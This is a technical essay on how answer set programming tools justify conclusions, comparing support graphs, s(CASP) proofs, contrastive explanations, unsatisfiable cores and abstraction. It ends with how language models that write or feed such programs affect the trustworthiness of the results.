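Deleting the negative statements from a finished proof can make an irrelevant fact look like a reason for the conclusion. Muñiz Castro tries this on a program that sends people to prison if they drive with more than 30 mg/l of alcohol or resist authority. Clare drove with a level of 5 and didn't resist, so the program declares her innocent. An option of s(CASP) called `pos` removes the negative statements but keeps the positive ones below them. In the resulting text, Clare is innocent because she has driven and because her alcohol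 level is 5, which is at most 30. Her driving is not a reason for her innocence. The dual rules had repeated it as an earlier premise in the proof that she doesn't deserve punishment, and the deletion moved it up next to the verdict.

### What the program has no record of

Default negation relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever the program can't derive is false. The sentence about the heart patient's pregnancy is therefore true even if she is pregnant but nobody has recorded it.

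The same gap can help the donkey. If someone deletes line 5, which records the donkey's age, the program can no longer derive that the donkey is old. Line 1 then can't apply, and the donkey joins the band in the only answer set, although it is still 25. The explanation that there is no evidence of old age is correct, but it doesn't help a manager who doesn't know that the age is missing.

A detailed proof can show whether a negative conclusion rests on recorded data or on missing data. If the recorded age is five, s(CASP) derives `not old(d)` from that number. If no age is recorded, the proof states that there is no evidence of one. The difference also matters for Clare's verdict. In xclingo, Muñiz Castro labels the rule for that verdict "innocent by default", and Clare would get the same explanation if the police had never tested her. s(CASP) cites the measurement if there is one. A court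 that presumes innocence may not need to know whether Clare was tested, but someone checking the work of the police would.

Programmers can also make the program more demanding, by requiring `-pregnant` instead of `not pregnant`:

```
recommend(drug) :- needs(drug), -pregnant.
-pregnant       :- test(negative).
```

Now the program recommends the drug only if there is a negative test. But it recommends nothing when the record has no test result, even for an elderly man, until someone adds rules for the obvious cases.

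A less strict solution is to write the closed-world assumption down as a rule. The plain version, `-pregnant :- not pregnant.`, lets through the same patients as before, but it turns a hidden convention into a step that has a name and can carry a label, such as "counted as not pregnant because the record mentions no pregnancy". Even a support graph would include this step, since clingo treats `-pregnant` like any other atom. The rule becomes more useful with a condition:

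```
-pregnant :- questionnaire_complete, not pregnant.
```

The program then draws a conclusion from a missing record only if someone has asked the question, and the explanation shows that someone did. No rule can guarantee that the patient answered truthfully or that the test is recent. This possibility of error is a reason to print such premises, since a doctor can correct a mistaken assumption only if she can see it.

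### 59,049 explanations for one false atom

Suppose ten rules could derive an atom x, three premises fail in each rule, and no premise occurs in more than one rule. An explanation of why x is false needs to name only one failed premise per rule. There are three options for each rule, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, minimal explanations. Each names ten of the same thirty failed premises. If those premises have several explanations of their own, the number grows further.

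Such growth also occurs in ordinary programs. Fandinno and Schulz describe a light that goes on when someone presses switches a and b together, and goes off when someone presses c and d together. If someone presses a and b at the start and nothing happens afterwards, the light being on has one off-line justification at the next moment and six at the moment after that. Two of the six are circular: the light is on because it isn't off, and it isn't off because it is on. The number of justifications grows exponentially with the number of moments at which nothing happens. A causal graph, which ignores the negative premises, gives a single justification at each moment.

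For x, s(CASP) avoids the problem because its dual rules use only the first failed premise of each rule as a reason. A single explanation proves that x is false as well as all 59,049 do. Fandinno and Schulz mention that some explanation methods for databases and for Prolog also use only the first failed premise.

Someone who wants to change the result needs to know every condition that failed for a given rule. Suppose x is the approval of a loan, and an applicant learns from the explanation that her income is too low for the first type of loan. This is correct, but the explanation leaves out two other conditions for that loan that also fail. When she finds a better-paid job and applies again, she is refused because of those two conditions.

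A list of the thirty failed premises, grouped by rule, would tell her everything. LABAS does roughly this if the failed premises are exceptions that apply, such as `not bankrupt` for a bankrupt applicant. Each of the ten arguments for x then has three successful attackers, and the justification of the false atom x includes all thirty attack trees.

The advantage disappears if the question is about a true atom that depends on the absence of x, as in the rule `reject :- not x.` An attack tree for `reject` must include all ten arguments for x and one attacker for each, so there are again 59,049 trees. LABAS gives any one of them as a justification. The applicant would therefore learn more by asking why she didn't get the loan than by asking why the bank rejected her, although to her the two questions mean the same thing.

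As with the firing squads, the list stays short if the brackets are not multiplied out. Ten brackets with three alternatives each hold the same information as the full list in only thirty entries, although Fandinno and Schulz note that such formulas no longer meet the usual standard of a minimal explanation. Thirty organised entries are more useful than ten arbitrary ones to an applicant deciding what to do next.

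Shared premises can also allow a shorter explanation. If one failed premise occurs in all ten rules, and each rule has two other failed premises of its own, there are 1,025 minimal explanations. In 1,024 of them, every rule fails for a separate reason. Most people would want the remaining one, which contains only the shared premise. A tool that stops at the first explanation may miss it.

### Reasons that lead back to the conclusion

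In the proof that s(CASP) gives for the sale, the manager sells the donkey because it isn't a musician, and it isn't a musician because the manager is assumed to sell it. The same program also allows a proof that the donkey joins the band:

```
musician(d)
|- donkey(d)
`- not sold(d)
   |- donkey(d)        (already proved)
   |- old(d)
   |  |- donkey(d)     (already proved)
   |  `- age(d,25)
   `- musician(d)      (assumed)
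```

Both proofs are correct, so neither can show that its conclusion was necessary. The donkey's age is a reason to sell in the proof of the sale, and it also appears here under `not sold(d)`, again because the dual rules repeat earlier premises.

A mathematical theory by Denecker and colleagues, which Fandinno and Schulz summarise, treats such a circle as an endless chain of reasons that alternates between "sold" and "not a musician". Different meanings of negation correspond to different ways of evaluating such chains. In the well-founded model, this chain is undefined. Under answer set semantics, it has the truth value of its first negative statement, `not musician(d)`, which is true in one answer set and false in the other, so one can't tell whether the chain justifies anything without knowing the answer set.

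The circular explanation still shows that the sale and the donkey's absence from the band can both be true under the rules. This answers the question of a planner who wants to know whether a proposed solution is consistent.

Readers also cannot reasonably expect more from a local explanation when the program leaves the matter open. Pontelli and colleagues introduce assumptions for guessed atoms because no meaningful explanation of those atoms can be constructed. But readers need to see the word "assumed". Without it, "sold because not a musician" sounds as if the donkey had been shown not to be a musician.

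The circle doesn't show that the manager had a choice, either, because s(CASP) gives the same circle when the ban on musicians over 21 makes the sale inevitable. Why-not provenance can explain why an atom is undecided in the well-founded model, but such an atom may still be true in every answer set. For the original program, it would attribute the open outcome to lines 1 and 2, the donkey's age and the absence of any fact that settles the matter. Fandinno and Schulz give an example with only one answer set in which the method still requires changes to the program before it counts a true atom as settled. The same happens in the donkey program once the ban is added.

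### Atoms that are false together

A circle of reasons can also arise where there was never any choice. Suppose the band is in Bremen and wants to know which villages it can reach by road:

```
reach(bremen).
reach(Y) :- reach(X), road(X,Y).
road(a,b).
road(b,a).
```

Villages a and b have a road between them, but no road connects them to Bremen. The only answer set contains neither `reach(a)` nor `reach(b)`. A method that explains step by step why the band can't reach a has to give a circular explanation. The band can't reach a because it can't reach b, from which the only road to a leads, and it can't reach b because it can't reach a.

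This circle differs from the one in the reasoning about the sale and the band, although the two sound alike. The donkey's circle runs through default negation, and reversing it gives a second answer set. In the program, the circle between the villages contains no default negation, and there is no other answer set to be found by reversing it. If the band could reach both villages, the road rules would be satisfied, but nothing would have brought the band to either village in the first place. A reader who sees only two statements that refer to each other can't tell which kind of circle it is.

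The two villages are unreachable because no road enters the pair from outside. In general, a group of atoms is false if every rule for a member of the group either has a failed premise or requires another member of the group to be true. Logicians call such a group an unfounded set. The reason applies to the group as a whole, since a single road from Bremen to either village would make both reachable.

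A finite tree of single steps can't show why a and b are false when each depends on the other. Every branch would have to end at a fact, an atom without rules, or an assumption, but the branch for a leads to b and back to a, so it never ends unless the tool cuts it. Calling a or b an assumption would be wrong, because nobody guessed its truth value.

Off-line justifications show that the two atoms depend on each other in a circle, while LABAS and xASP2 give no further reason for either atom. The off-line graph also includes the missing roads from Bremen to a and from Bremen to b, so a careful reader could work out the reason for the group as a whole. Fandinno and Schulz give this group reason when they describe a pair of this kind in words, saying that the two atoms depend on each other, so there is no reason to believe either.

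A tool could do this by merging the circle into a single node labelled "no road leads into this group". For an island of a hundred villages, one sentence would replace a hundred interdependent ones. The check is finite and simple: it starts in Bremen, follows every road until no new village appears, and looks for a or b on the resulting list. This is the procedure that computes the smallest set satisfying a reduct, and it can prove an absence only by completing the search.

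Debugging tools already work with such groups. According to Fandinno and Schulz, spock and Ouroboros, two programs that explain why a proposed set of atoms is not an answer set, report unfounded atoms as one possible error. A user puzzled by the missing villages could propose an answer set that includes both and ask what is wrong with it. The reply would concern the two villages together, as an answer to "why can't we reach a?" should.

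## Questions that one justification does not answer

With the ban on musicians over 21, the manager's program has six lines:

```
1   sold(D)     :- donkey(D), old(D), not musician(D).
2   musician(D) :- donkey(D), not sold(D).
3   old(D)      :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A > 10.
4   donkey(d).
5   age(d,25).
6   :- musician(D), age(D,A), A > 21.
```

Line 6 forces the sale, but neither the support graph of `sold(d)` nor the s(CASP) proof gives it as a reason. Someone who asks why the manager sold the donkey instead of keeping it in the band needs to know about line 6. To give line 6 as a reason, an explanation has to compare what happened with what the person expected.

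### Why the sale and not the band?

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs* (Mallinger, 2025) gives the example of a program that classifies a bird as a crow when the user expected a magpie. The user already knows that it is a bird, so mentioning its feathers and beak does not help. A useful explanation is that the bird has dark wings, while a magpie would have white ones. The philosopher Lipton argued in 1990 that "why a crow rather than a magpie?" requires only this difference, whereas "why a crow, and why not a magpie?" requires a full explanation of both parts.

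Eiter, Geibinger and Oetsch (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations for Answer-Set Programs*, turned this idea into a definition. The user names an atom from the answer set and the atom they expected instead, called the foil. They can also mark rules as fixed, and list facts that could have been true but aren't, such as white wings. The explanation then takes three steps:

1. Change the program so that it has an answer set with the foil and without the original atom. The change may remove rules that aren't fixed and add facts from the list, but it may not remove more rules than necessary.
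2. Find a minimal set of rules that derives the original atom in the original program, and a minimal set that derives the foil in the changed program.
3. Delete the rules that the two sets share, and all fixed rules.

For the bird, this leaves dark wings as the reason for "crow", white wings as the reason for "magpie", and dark wings as the fact that must be removed. In their survey, Eiter and colleagues apply the definition to the donkey program with the ban, treating the facts as fixed. The right column of the table shows the result without the ban.

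| | With the ban | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Rules behind the sale | lines 1 and 3 | lines 1 and 3 |
| Rules behind the place in the band | line 2 | line 2 |
| What has to go | line 6 | nothing |

The last row shows whether the manager had a choice, which a support graph does not show. Without the ban, the program already has an answer set in which the donkey is a musician, so nothing needs to change and the manager had a choice. With the ban, part of the program must be removed to get such an answer set, so the manager had no choice. Removing line 6 makes the place in the band possible but not certain, because the definition requires only one suitable answer set and the five-line program also has an answer set in which the manager sells the donkey.

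The same test works for the program with the donkey and the cat, where three constraints leave only the answer set in which the manager keeps both. Suppose only the constraints may change, and someone asks why the manager keeps the donkey instead of selling it. There are two contrastive explanations. One removes the constraint against selling both animals, and the other removes the constraint against selling the donkey while the cat plays. Either explanation shows that the program left no choice, but a reader who sees only one won't learn that both constraints prevent the sale.

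### Which changes count

The result depends heavily on what the user marks as fixed. If the donkey's age isn't fixed, a second explanation removes line 5. Without a recorded age, the program can't derive that the donkey is old, and the ban doesn't apply either. This explanation is correct but useless to the manager, because deleting the record doesn't change the donkey's age. Adding `age(d,20)` to the list of possible facts doesn't help, since line 2 puts the donkey in the band without using its age, and the explanation keeps only what the derivation needs.

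Geibinger (2023), in *Explainable Answer-set Programming*, describes a variant that keeps all the rules and changes as few facts as possible. In an invented example, a program classifies a bug as a beetle, but would have classified it as a fly if it had five eyes instead of two. For the donkey, deleting the age is again the smaller change under this variant, because replacing 25 with 20 takes both a deletion and an addition. Geibinger notes that the right way to measure the difference depends on the problem.

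The two statements of the definition also differ slightly. If the user asks about several atoms, the survey requires all of them to be absent from the new answer set, while Mallinger requires only that at least one is absent. So if the manager sold two donkeys and the user asks why, keeping just one counts as an alternative only under Mallinger's version.

Some questions compare two cases instead of two outcomes for one case. A bank customer may ask why someone with a similar background got a better credit rating. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines this problem for propositional logic. An answer consists of a formula true of one case, a formula true of the other, and a shared context. For example, if a manager sells old donkeys and keeps young ones, the answer for a 25-year-old and a nine-year-old donkey is "old" and "not old", with "donkey" as the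 shared context. Under this definition, the best answer is the shortest in total and, among equally short ones, the one with the most shared context, so that features common to both donkeys aren't presented as differences.

Sometimes the person asking has forgotten a rule. A related method, model reconciliation, takes one program for the system and another for what the user believes, and changes the user's program until it also yields the disputed conclusion. For a manager who remembers only lines 1 to 5, adding line 6 would be enough.

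### The cost of a comparison

For ground programs without disjunction, deciding whether a contrastive explanation exists is NP-complete, the same as deciding whether an answer set exists. The problem is in NP because one can guess the changed program together with its answer set and check both quickly. It is NP-hard because, when every rule is fixed, it includes the search for an answer set with given atoms. With disjunction, both problems move up one level, to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Checking that a change removes no more than necessary is a separate task, because it requires showing that no smaller change works. Geibinger and colleagues prove that the problem of comparing two cases is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even in ordinary propositional logic.

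The survey lists no system for contrastive explanations of answer sets, but Mallinger has written one and published the code. It couldn't use clingo's grounder, which drops rules that have no effect on the answer sets. In the bird program, nothing derives white wings, so an ordinary grounder would discard the rule for magpies, which the explanation needs. Mallinger's grounder therefore generates every possible instance of every rule. The tool then represents the program as data, makes each removable rule optional, and uses clingo to search for a version that yields the foil.

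| Sudoku grid | Ground rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 253 | 0.13 seconds |
| 9×9 | 7,399 | 3.5 seconds |
| 16×16 | 80,177 | 42 seconds |
| 25×25 | 500,701 | 306 seconds |

These times are for a very simple question, why a cell can't contain a 1 when its neighbour already does. The times were less predictable for colouring a graph with five colours. For a graph with 120 nodes, the tool needed between 47 and 65 seconds, depending on which node the question was about. With 125 nodes, one question took just under three minutes and another took half an hour.

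In Mallinger's smaller colouring example, the tool also returned explanations that the definition excludes because they remove more than they have to. Nodes one and two are each linked to node three. Node one is green and node two is red, so with three colours available, node three has to be blue. When asked why node three isn't green, the tool returned six explanations. The first removes the colour of node one, and the second removes the link between nodes one and three. Each of the other four contains one of these changes plus an unnecessary one, such as removing the colour of node two. A user who read one of those four would think that green requires a bigger change than it does.

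### Asking why there is no answer set

Adding `:- sold(d).` to the program with the ban leaves no answer sets, which shows that the sale was inevitable. In their survey, Eiter and colleagues reduce several other questions to the same form, by adding constraints to a program that has answer sets and explaining why the result has none.

| Question | What to add |
|---|---|
| Why is a in every answer set? | `:- a.` |
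| Why is a in no answer set? | `:- not a.` |
| Why is a in this answer set? | `:- a.`, and constraints that keep every other atom as it is |
| Why is this answer set the best? | a constraint that requires a lower penalty |

Take the sale in the five-line program, without the ban. We keep the other atoms as they are, so d is an old donkey of 25 and isn't a musician. If we now forbid the sale, line 1 is violated and no answer set remains. The contradiction depends on having fixed `musician(d)` as false, the same guess that xASP2 marks as an assumption. The question about every answer set fixes nothing, and for the five-line program it fails, because the answer set with the musician survives `:- sold(d).`

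The reduction for a single answer set works because, in programs made of ordinary and disjunctive rules, no answer set is contained in a larger one, so removing one atom and keeping the rest never produces another answer set. With choice rules, it can. A program with the fact `donkey(d).` and the rule `{ sold(D) } :- donkey(D).` has two answer sets, which differ only in whether they include the sale. If we forbid the sale, the answer set without it remains, so there is no contradiction to explain. According to Eiter and colleagues, the choice itself then justifies the atom, and no better explanation exists. The remaining answer set still shows that the manager could have kept the donkey.

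To illustrate why a solution is optimal, suppose the five-line program also contains a nine-year-old donkey, e, and a weak constraint with a penalty of 1 for each musician. In the best answer set, d is sold and e is a musician, for a total penalty of 1. To explain why no answer set is better, we require a penalty below 1, which means no musicians. That is impossible because e isn't old, so it can't be sold under line 1, and line 2 then makes it a musician. This explanation doesn't involve the 25-year-old donkey.

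These reductions turn several questions into the hard problem of showing that a program has no answer set. For ground programs without disjunction, an answer set is a short proof that a solution exists, but showing that none exists is coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, every proof system whose proofs can be checked quickly will lack short proofs for some programs that have no answer set.

### Rules that can't hold together

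The contradictory version of the donkey program adds two lines to the ban:

```
7   canSing(d).
8   :- not musician(D), canSing(D).
```

The debugging tool DWASP looks for a minimal unsatisfiable core. It adds an atom that acts as a switch to each rule that might be at fault, and the solver WASP finds a set of switches that can't all be on. According to the survey, DWASP is the only one of eight explanation and debugging tools that supports disjunction, choice rules, aggregates and weak constraints.

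Default negation complicates the idea of a core. Lines 7 and 8 alone have no answer set, because no rule derives `musician(d)`. But adding lines 2 and 4 puts the donkey in the band and restores an answer set, so lines 7 and 8 don't cause the program's inconsistency. Researchers therefore use a stricter notion, strong inconsistency, which requires that a set of rules still have no answer set whatever other rules of the program one adds. In the donkey program, the smallest such set is lines 5 to 8.

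If a program contains two unrelated conflicts, repairing one core isn't enough. The reader also has to work out how the rules in a core conflict. This is easy when the core has four lines, and Eiter and colleagues report that the approach worked well for product configuration, where a core translates readily into an explanation. They consider it unclear how to present cores to non-experts in general. Geibinger similarly distinguishes debugging for an engineer, who can read rules, from explaining a contradiction to an end user.

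UCOREXPLAIN, the tool behind the Sudoku explanations, adds the missing argument. It also gives rules switches, and it adds a rule that makes the program contradictory if the statement to be explained is true. It then looks for rules from which simple derivation steps lead to a contradiction. Where several sets of rules would do, the user's order of preference decides. For the sale under the ban, such steps give a short argument:

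1. The donkey is 25, so line 6 keeps it out of the band.
2. Line 2 would put it in the band if the manager didn't sell it.
3. So the manager sells it.

This argument contains no assumption and shows that the sale was inevitable. It uses line 2 to explain the sale, although the head of that line is `musician(d)`. Support graphs and xASP2 can't do this, because they explain a true atom only by a rule with that atom in its head. The argument doesn't use lines 1 and 3, so it doesn't depend on the age at which a donkey counts as old. A user who wants to see those lines can rank them higher.

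The drawback of simple steps is that they don't find every contradiction. Suppose we add a fourth constraint to the program with the donkey and the cat, so that the manager can't keep both animals either. The constraints now forbid every combination, but each involves two undecided atoms, so no simple step applies. To find the contradiction, one has to consider separately the cases where the manager sells the donkey and where it stays.

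### Step by step, in outline, and by machine

Stepping leaves such decisions to the user, who builds the solution they expected one rule at a time until something goes wrong. In the contradictory program, a user who expects the donkey to be in the band applies line 2 and runs into the ban, while a user who expects a sale applies line 1 and runs into line 8. Each sees only the half of the conflict that affects their expectation. That is often the half they want, but someone who needs to see the whole conflict has to try both paths.

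A fourth method leaves out detail. It removes chosen atoms from the program, together with the rules that derive them. If a removed atom occurs in the body of another rule, that rule becomes a choice. Leaving out `sold(d)` and `old(d)` reduces the contradictory program to this:

```
{ musician(d) } :- donkey(d).
:- musician(d), age(d,25), 25 > 21.
:- not musician(d), canSing(d).
donkey(d).   age(d,25).   canSing(d).
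```

Removing the omitted atoms from any answer set of the original program gives an answer set of the reduced program. The reduced program has no answer set, so the original has none either. The remaining atoms form a blocker set, so the conflict does not depend on selling old donkeys.

Eiter and colleagues call this blocker set minimal, but under their description of the method we can remove one more atom, `donkey(d)`. The first rule then becomes the unconditional choice `{ musician(d) }.`, and the two constraints still contradict each other. The remaining atoms concern the donkey's age, its singing and its place in the band, as do the four lines in the core.

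Software can find such sets by starting with a rough outline and restoring atoms as needed. For programs with variables, it can also merge values. For example, merging all ages over 21 into one value would keep the ban intact and let a single explanation cover many old musicians.

Proof logs, by contrast, record a resolution proof so that a separate program can check a solver's report that no answer set exists. For the donkey, this proof can take a single resolution step, because after grounding and simplification, lines 6 and 8 amount to "d is not a musician" and "d is a musician". The log can confirm the solver's result and still contain nothing about age or singing, because the grounder has already processed both.

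Logicians have also developed proof systems to explain why an atom is in every answer set, including a sequent calculus that Eiter and Geibinger published in 2025. Geibinger says that proofs in an older type of calculus, based on tableaux, are difficult to turn into something people can read.

### The donkey that is tired if it plays

A program can have no answer set even though it contains no constraint. Suppose the donkey plays tonight if it isn't tired, and is tired if it plays:

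```
tired :- plays.
plays :- not tired.
```

This is an odd loop, a circular dependency with an odd number of negations. If the donkey plays, it is tired, and then it no longer has a reason to play. If it doesn't play, nothing makes it tired, so it should play.

Besides unfounded atoms, spock and Ouroboros also report unsatisfied rules and atoms without support, according to Fandinno and Schulz. Applied to the four possible candidates, these categories give four different faults:

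| Candidate contains | Fault |
|---|---|
| neither atom | the rule for `plays` applies, but `plays` is missing |
| `plays` | the rule for `tired` applies, but `tired` is missing |
| `tired` | no rule supports `tired` |
| both atoms | no rule supports `plays` |

All four reports are correct, but a programmer who follows them one at a time will end up back at the first candidate, because fixing each fault leads to another candidate with its own fault. The common cause is visible only in Clark's completion, where the donkey is tired exactly when it plays, and plays exactly when it isn't tired. Together, these conditions imply a contradiction, that the donkey is tired exactly when it isn't.

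An unsatisfiable core does better, since it contains both rules and nothing else. But a core lists only rules that are present, so it suggests deleting one of them, although adding the fact `tired.` would also restore a solution, in which the donkey rests. xclingo's method of relaxing constraints doesn't help here because there are no constraints to relax. Leaving out atoms doesn't help either, because the contradiction disappears if either of the two atoms is omitted. Stepping may be the most instructive method in this case. The user lets the donkey play, sees that it is now tired, and finds that their first step is no longer allowed.

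None of these methods can identify the actual mistake, which is that the program doesn't represent time. The programmer has to know that the donkey should be tired after playing. Some odd loops are also deliberate, such as the rule with `fail` and `not fail` that can replace the ban on older musicians, and a tool can't distinguish these from accidental loops by their form.

### Questions about many answer sets

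In their 2026 survey, Eiter and colleagues found no method designed specifically to explain why an answer set is optimal, although the reduction to a contradiction covers that question. They also found no existing method to explain why an atom is present or absent in a particular collection of answer sets, or why a program has so many or so few answer sets.

Suppose the manager has two old donkeys, d and e, no ban on older musicians, and a constraint that allows at most one musician. There are three answer sets: the manager sells both donkeys, keeps only d, or keeps only e. Someone might ask why the manager sells e whenever d is in the band. We can still answer this, because the relevant answer sets share a property that we can write as a constraint. We add `:- not musician(d).` and ask why `sold(e)` is in every remaining answer set. If a user instead picks five answer sets from a list of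 hundreds because they look odd, the five may share no such property, or the user may want help finding it. Explaining the atom separately in each set would give five reasons without showing what the sets have in common.

A justification of one answer set also doesn't explain the number of answer sets. With ten old donkeys and no limit on musicians, the program has 1,024, because the manager can sell or keep each donkey independently. With a limit of one musician, only 11 remain. A person would explain the first number by the ten free choices and the second by the limit, but even justifying all 1,024 answer sets wouldn't provide either explanation. If the donkeys are interchangeable and only the number sold matters, the 1,024 answer sets also reduce to 11 distinct solutions, so Eiter and colleagues suggest that explanations should point out symmetries.

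Facets, which are atoms that occur in some answer sets but not in all, have been suggested as a possible starting point. The tool fasp lets users require or forbid these atoms one at a time and see how the remaining answer sets change. In the example of ten donkeys without a limit, requiring one donkey to be a musician halves the number of answer sets and leaves the other nine free to be musicians or not. With the limit, it leaves a single answer set. Users can discover the limit this way, but they have to supply the explanation themselves.

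Even explaining why a program has no answer set can require an idea that isn't in the program. Suppose a graph can't be coloured with three colours because four of its nodes are all linked to each other. For a person who knows the problem, that is enough of an explanation. But the rules contain no concept of such a group, only the six links and, for each link and colour, a ground constraint against using that colour at both ends, so a core would list 18 constraints. Eiter and colleagues write that nobody knows how to derive the short explanation automatically, and they suggest trying interpolation, a technique for extracting an intermediate statement from a proof.

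## What a justification guarantees, and what readers get from it

Researchers often recommend answer set programming because it is transparent. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), for example, calls rule-based representations "inherently more transparent" than neural networks. "Transparent" can mean that a conclusion follows from the rules, that the explanation records how the system reached the conclusion, or that the rules describe the world correctly. An explanation can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

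A sound justification method guarantees that the conclusion follows from the rules. Anyone with the program, the answer set and the graph can check this step by step, so it doesn't matter which tool produced the graph or how.

### Records and reconstructions

Arias and colleagues define an s(CASP) justification as the list of statements on the path of the successful proof, together with the proof that the constraints hold. Because s(CASP) has to build this proof to answer the query, the justification tree records the computation.

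The justification tree omits failed attempts. To prove `not sold(d)` for the five-year-old donkey, s(CASP) first tries the dual rule that requires d not to be a donkey. This fails, and the tree shows only the next rule, which succeeds. A manager won't need to see the failed attempt, but a programmer who wants to know why a query is slow might. If a query fails altogether, there is no successful path to print, and the proof of the negated query records a separate computation.

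A faithful record of a proof can also be a poor explanation. For example, s(CASP) lists `donkey(d)` among the reasons for `not musician(d)` because the proof used that premise.

Eiter and colleagues describe one other solver, ASPeRiX, whose explanations come from its computation. Most solvers guess the truth values of atoms, but ASPeRiX chooses which rule to apply next, so the rules it has applied can serve as the reason for each atom.

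Most of the other methods have to reconstruct the reasoning after the solver has finished. Suppose clasp first guesses that `sold(d)` is true and then concludes that the donkey isn't a musician. xASP2 would still draw a graph in which the sale follows from the assumption that the donkey isn't a musician. The graph reverses the order of clasp's steps, but it is a correct argument from the rules.

Reasons reconstructed after a decision are rightly distrusted, because they may have played no part in it. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her age, for example, can later cite a missing qualification. The risk is smaller with answer sets, because the graph can only contain rules that the solver also had, and those rules determine which sets are answer sets whatever order the solver works in. But it remains when a program has several answer sets. If the manager runs the five-line program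 in clingo and gets the sale, part of the reason is that the solver happened to reach that answer set first, which no support graph shows.

s(CASP) can't fill this gap afterwards. If the port of Gioia Tauro assigned its teams with clingo and then asked s(CASP) why one employee is in team A, the proof would accurately record what s(CASP) did, but for clingo's decision it would be a reconstruction like any other. Unless the port put the rest of the roster into the query, the proof might even belong to a different answer set, in which the employee is in team A but her colleagues are elsewhere.

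Eiter and colleagues suggest building explanation methods into the solvers, mainly to save the time spent reconstructing explanations afterward. Such a solver could also record the steps it used to reach its conclusions.

### A valid tree built on a wrong rule

Suppose the programmer mistypes line 3 of the donkey program, so that a donkey is old if its age exceeds 1 instead of 10. The manager now also has a three-year-old donkey, e, and asks s(CASP) about it. At the highest level of detail, and without the compiler's helper predicates, the proof is:

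```
sold(e)
|- donkey(e)
|- old(e)
|  |- donkey(e)        (already proved)
|  |- age(e,3)
|  `- 3 > 1
`- not musician(e)
   |- donkey(e)        (already proved)
   `- sold(e)          (assumed)
```

Every step follows from the program, and s(CASP) really took these steps. The sale is still a mistake.

Someone who knows donkeys can find the error quickly. A three-year-old donkey isn't old, so the error must be at `old(e)` or below it. They can easily check the recorded age against the donkey's papers. If the age is right, the error must be in line 3. In a program with hundreds of rules, this saves a lot of reading.

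But the tree doesn't expose the error in every case. For the 25-year-old donkey, 25 > 1 and 25 > 10 are both true, so if the tree hides comparisons, the explanation is the same as under the correct rule. The manager could approve a hundred sales of old donkeys without noticing the error.

Missing rules are harder to find, because a tree has no node for a condition that nobody wrote. Tudor and colleagues give an example with FOLD, a family of algorithms that learn rules from examples. From Tweety, a bird that flies, and Pengu, a penguin that doesn't, the algorithm learns these two rules (`ab` is again short for "abnormal"):

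```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

The program then concludes that an ostrich flies, because it is a bird and there is no evidence that it is a penguin. Tudor and colleagues say that people can easily see what such a program has learned and correct obvious mistakes. That is true of the ostrich, and the proof shows where the missing exception belongs. It is less true of a medical program that lacks a rule about a rare drug interaction, because the proof looks complete and only a doctor who already knows about the interaction will notice the missing rule.

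Someone has to compare the program with its source to find missing conditions systematically. In *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of tests for reasoning over legal rules, human experts make this comparison for a sample of the Prolog programs, checking whether each contains every legally relevant condition and states the facts of the case correctly.

### Native explanations and invented ones

Tudor and colleagues call explainability "native" to s(CASP). They write that a language model can also answer "why?", but that its explanation may fit a different solution or be a hallucination. In their table of 18 requirements for trustworthy AI, s(CASP) fully meets all but one (reasoning by analogy), while deep learning fails the requirement for explanations. The team, which includes developers of s(CASP), based these ratings on arguments and examples.

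The explanation can fairly be called "native" because it is the proof that produced the answer. When a language model explains its answer, it writes a new text, with no guarantee that the text describes what produced the answer. Ishay and Lee cite research which found that even the reasoning a model writes before answering can contradict its answer.

Tudor and colleagues also say that language models don't reason, which is hard to defend for current models. Their point about explanations doesn't depend on that claim, because a model can reason its way to the right answer and still give an inaccurate account of how it got there.

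An invented explanation can still be valid. Suppose a language model reads the donkey program and writes that line 3 makes the donkey old and line 1 then yields the sale, provided the donkey isn't a musician. A short program could check this explanation against the rules. If it passes, it supports the conclusion as well as xclingo's graph, which isn't a record of the solver's search either. So s(CASP) has a smaller advantage over a language model with checked explanations than the contrast between "native" and "hallucinated" suggests. Its advantage is that its explanation records how it reached the answer and doesn't need the extra check.

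### When a language model supplies the facts or the rules

Several of the s(CASP) applications that Tudor and colleagues present also contain a language model. In a chatbot that recommends restaurants, the model turns the customer's messages into facts about food preferences, budget and children. s(CASP) works out which facts are still missing and applies the rules for recommendations.

Suppose the rules cover allergies, and a customer mentions in passing that her son can't eat nuts, but the language model doesn't extract this. s(CASP) would then prove that a certain restaurant is suitable because it fits the budget and there is no evidence of an allergy in the family. The proof would be valid and native to s(CASP), but the recommendation would be dangerous. Printing the customer's own words next to each extracted fact would expose facts the model got wrong but not facts it missed, so the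 chatbot should also show her the full list of extracted facts before it recommends anything.

In another chatbot, built for conversation about films, the language model also supplies some of the connections between topics. One rule links two films if the same person acts in both. It links *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* through Leonardo DiCaprio, which anyone can check in the cast lists. The link from *Titanic* to a Batman film is a statement by the language model that in both "hero sacrifices himself for others". If someone asks s(CASP) why the Batman film is relevant, the proof has a single step, which repeats the language model's statement.

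A language model can also write the whole program, as in Ishay and Lee's system, where it then reads clingo's output and decides whether to accept the result or revise the program. Across puzzles, planning problems and reasoning with exceptions, this raised the average accuracy of five models from 51% to 78%. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved from 63% to 94%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they support Tudor and colleagues' view that a language model benefits from a logical reasoner.

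Justifications don't show whether the program describes the right problem. clingo can report a syntax error or a lack of answer sets, but only the language model that wrote the program checks whether it matches the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro with clingo solved about 75% of a set of 100 unconventional Sudoku puzzles. If a program misstates one of a puzzle's special rules and the language model accepts the result, xclingo could still justify every digit of the wrong solution.

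Better models make this problem less visible. In the experiments of *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), clingo could parse every program the frontier models wrote, but some programs ran and derived the wrong value. *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests models on Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming, also warns that a program that runs isn't necessarily correct. A solver reports an error when it can't parse a program, but a wrong value derived by a program that runs still has a valid justification.

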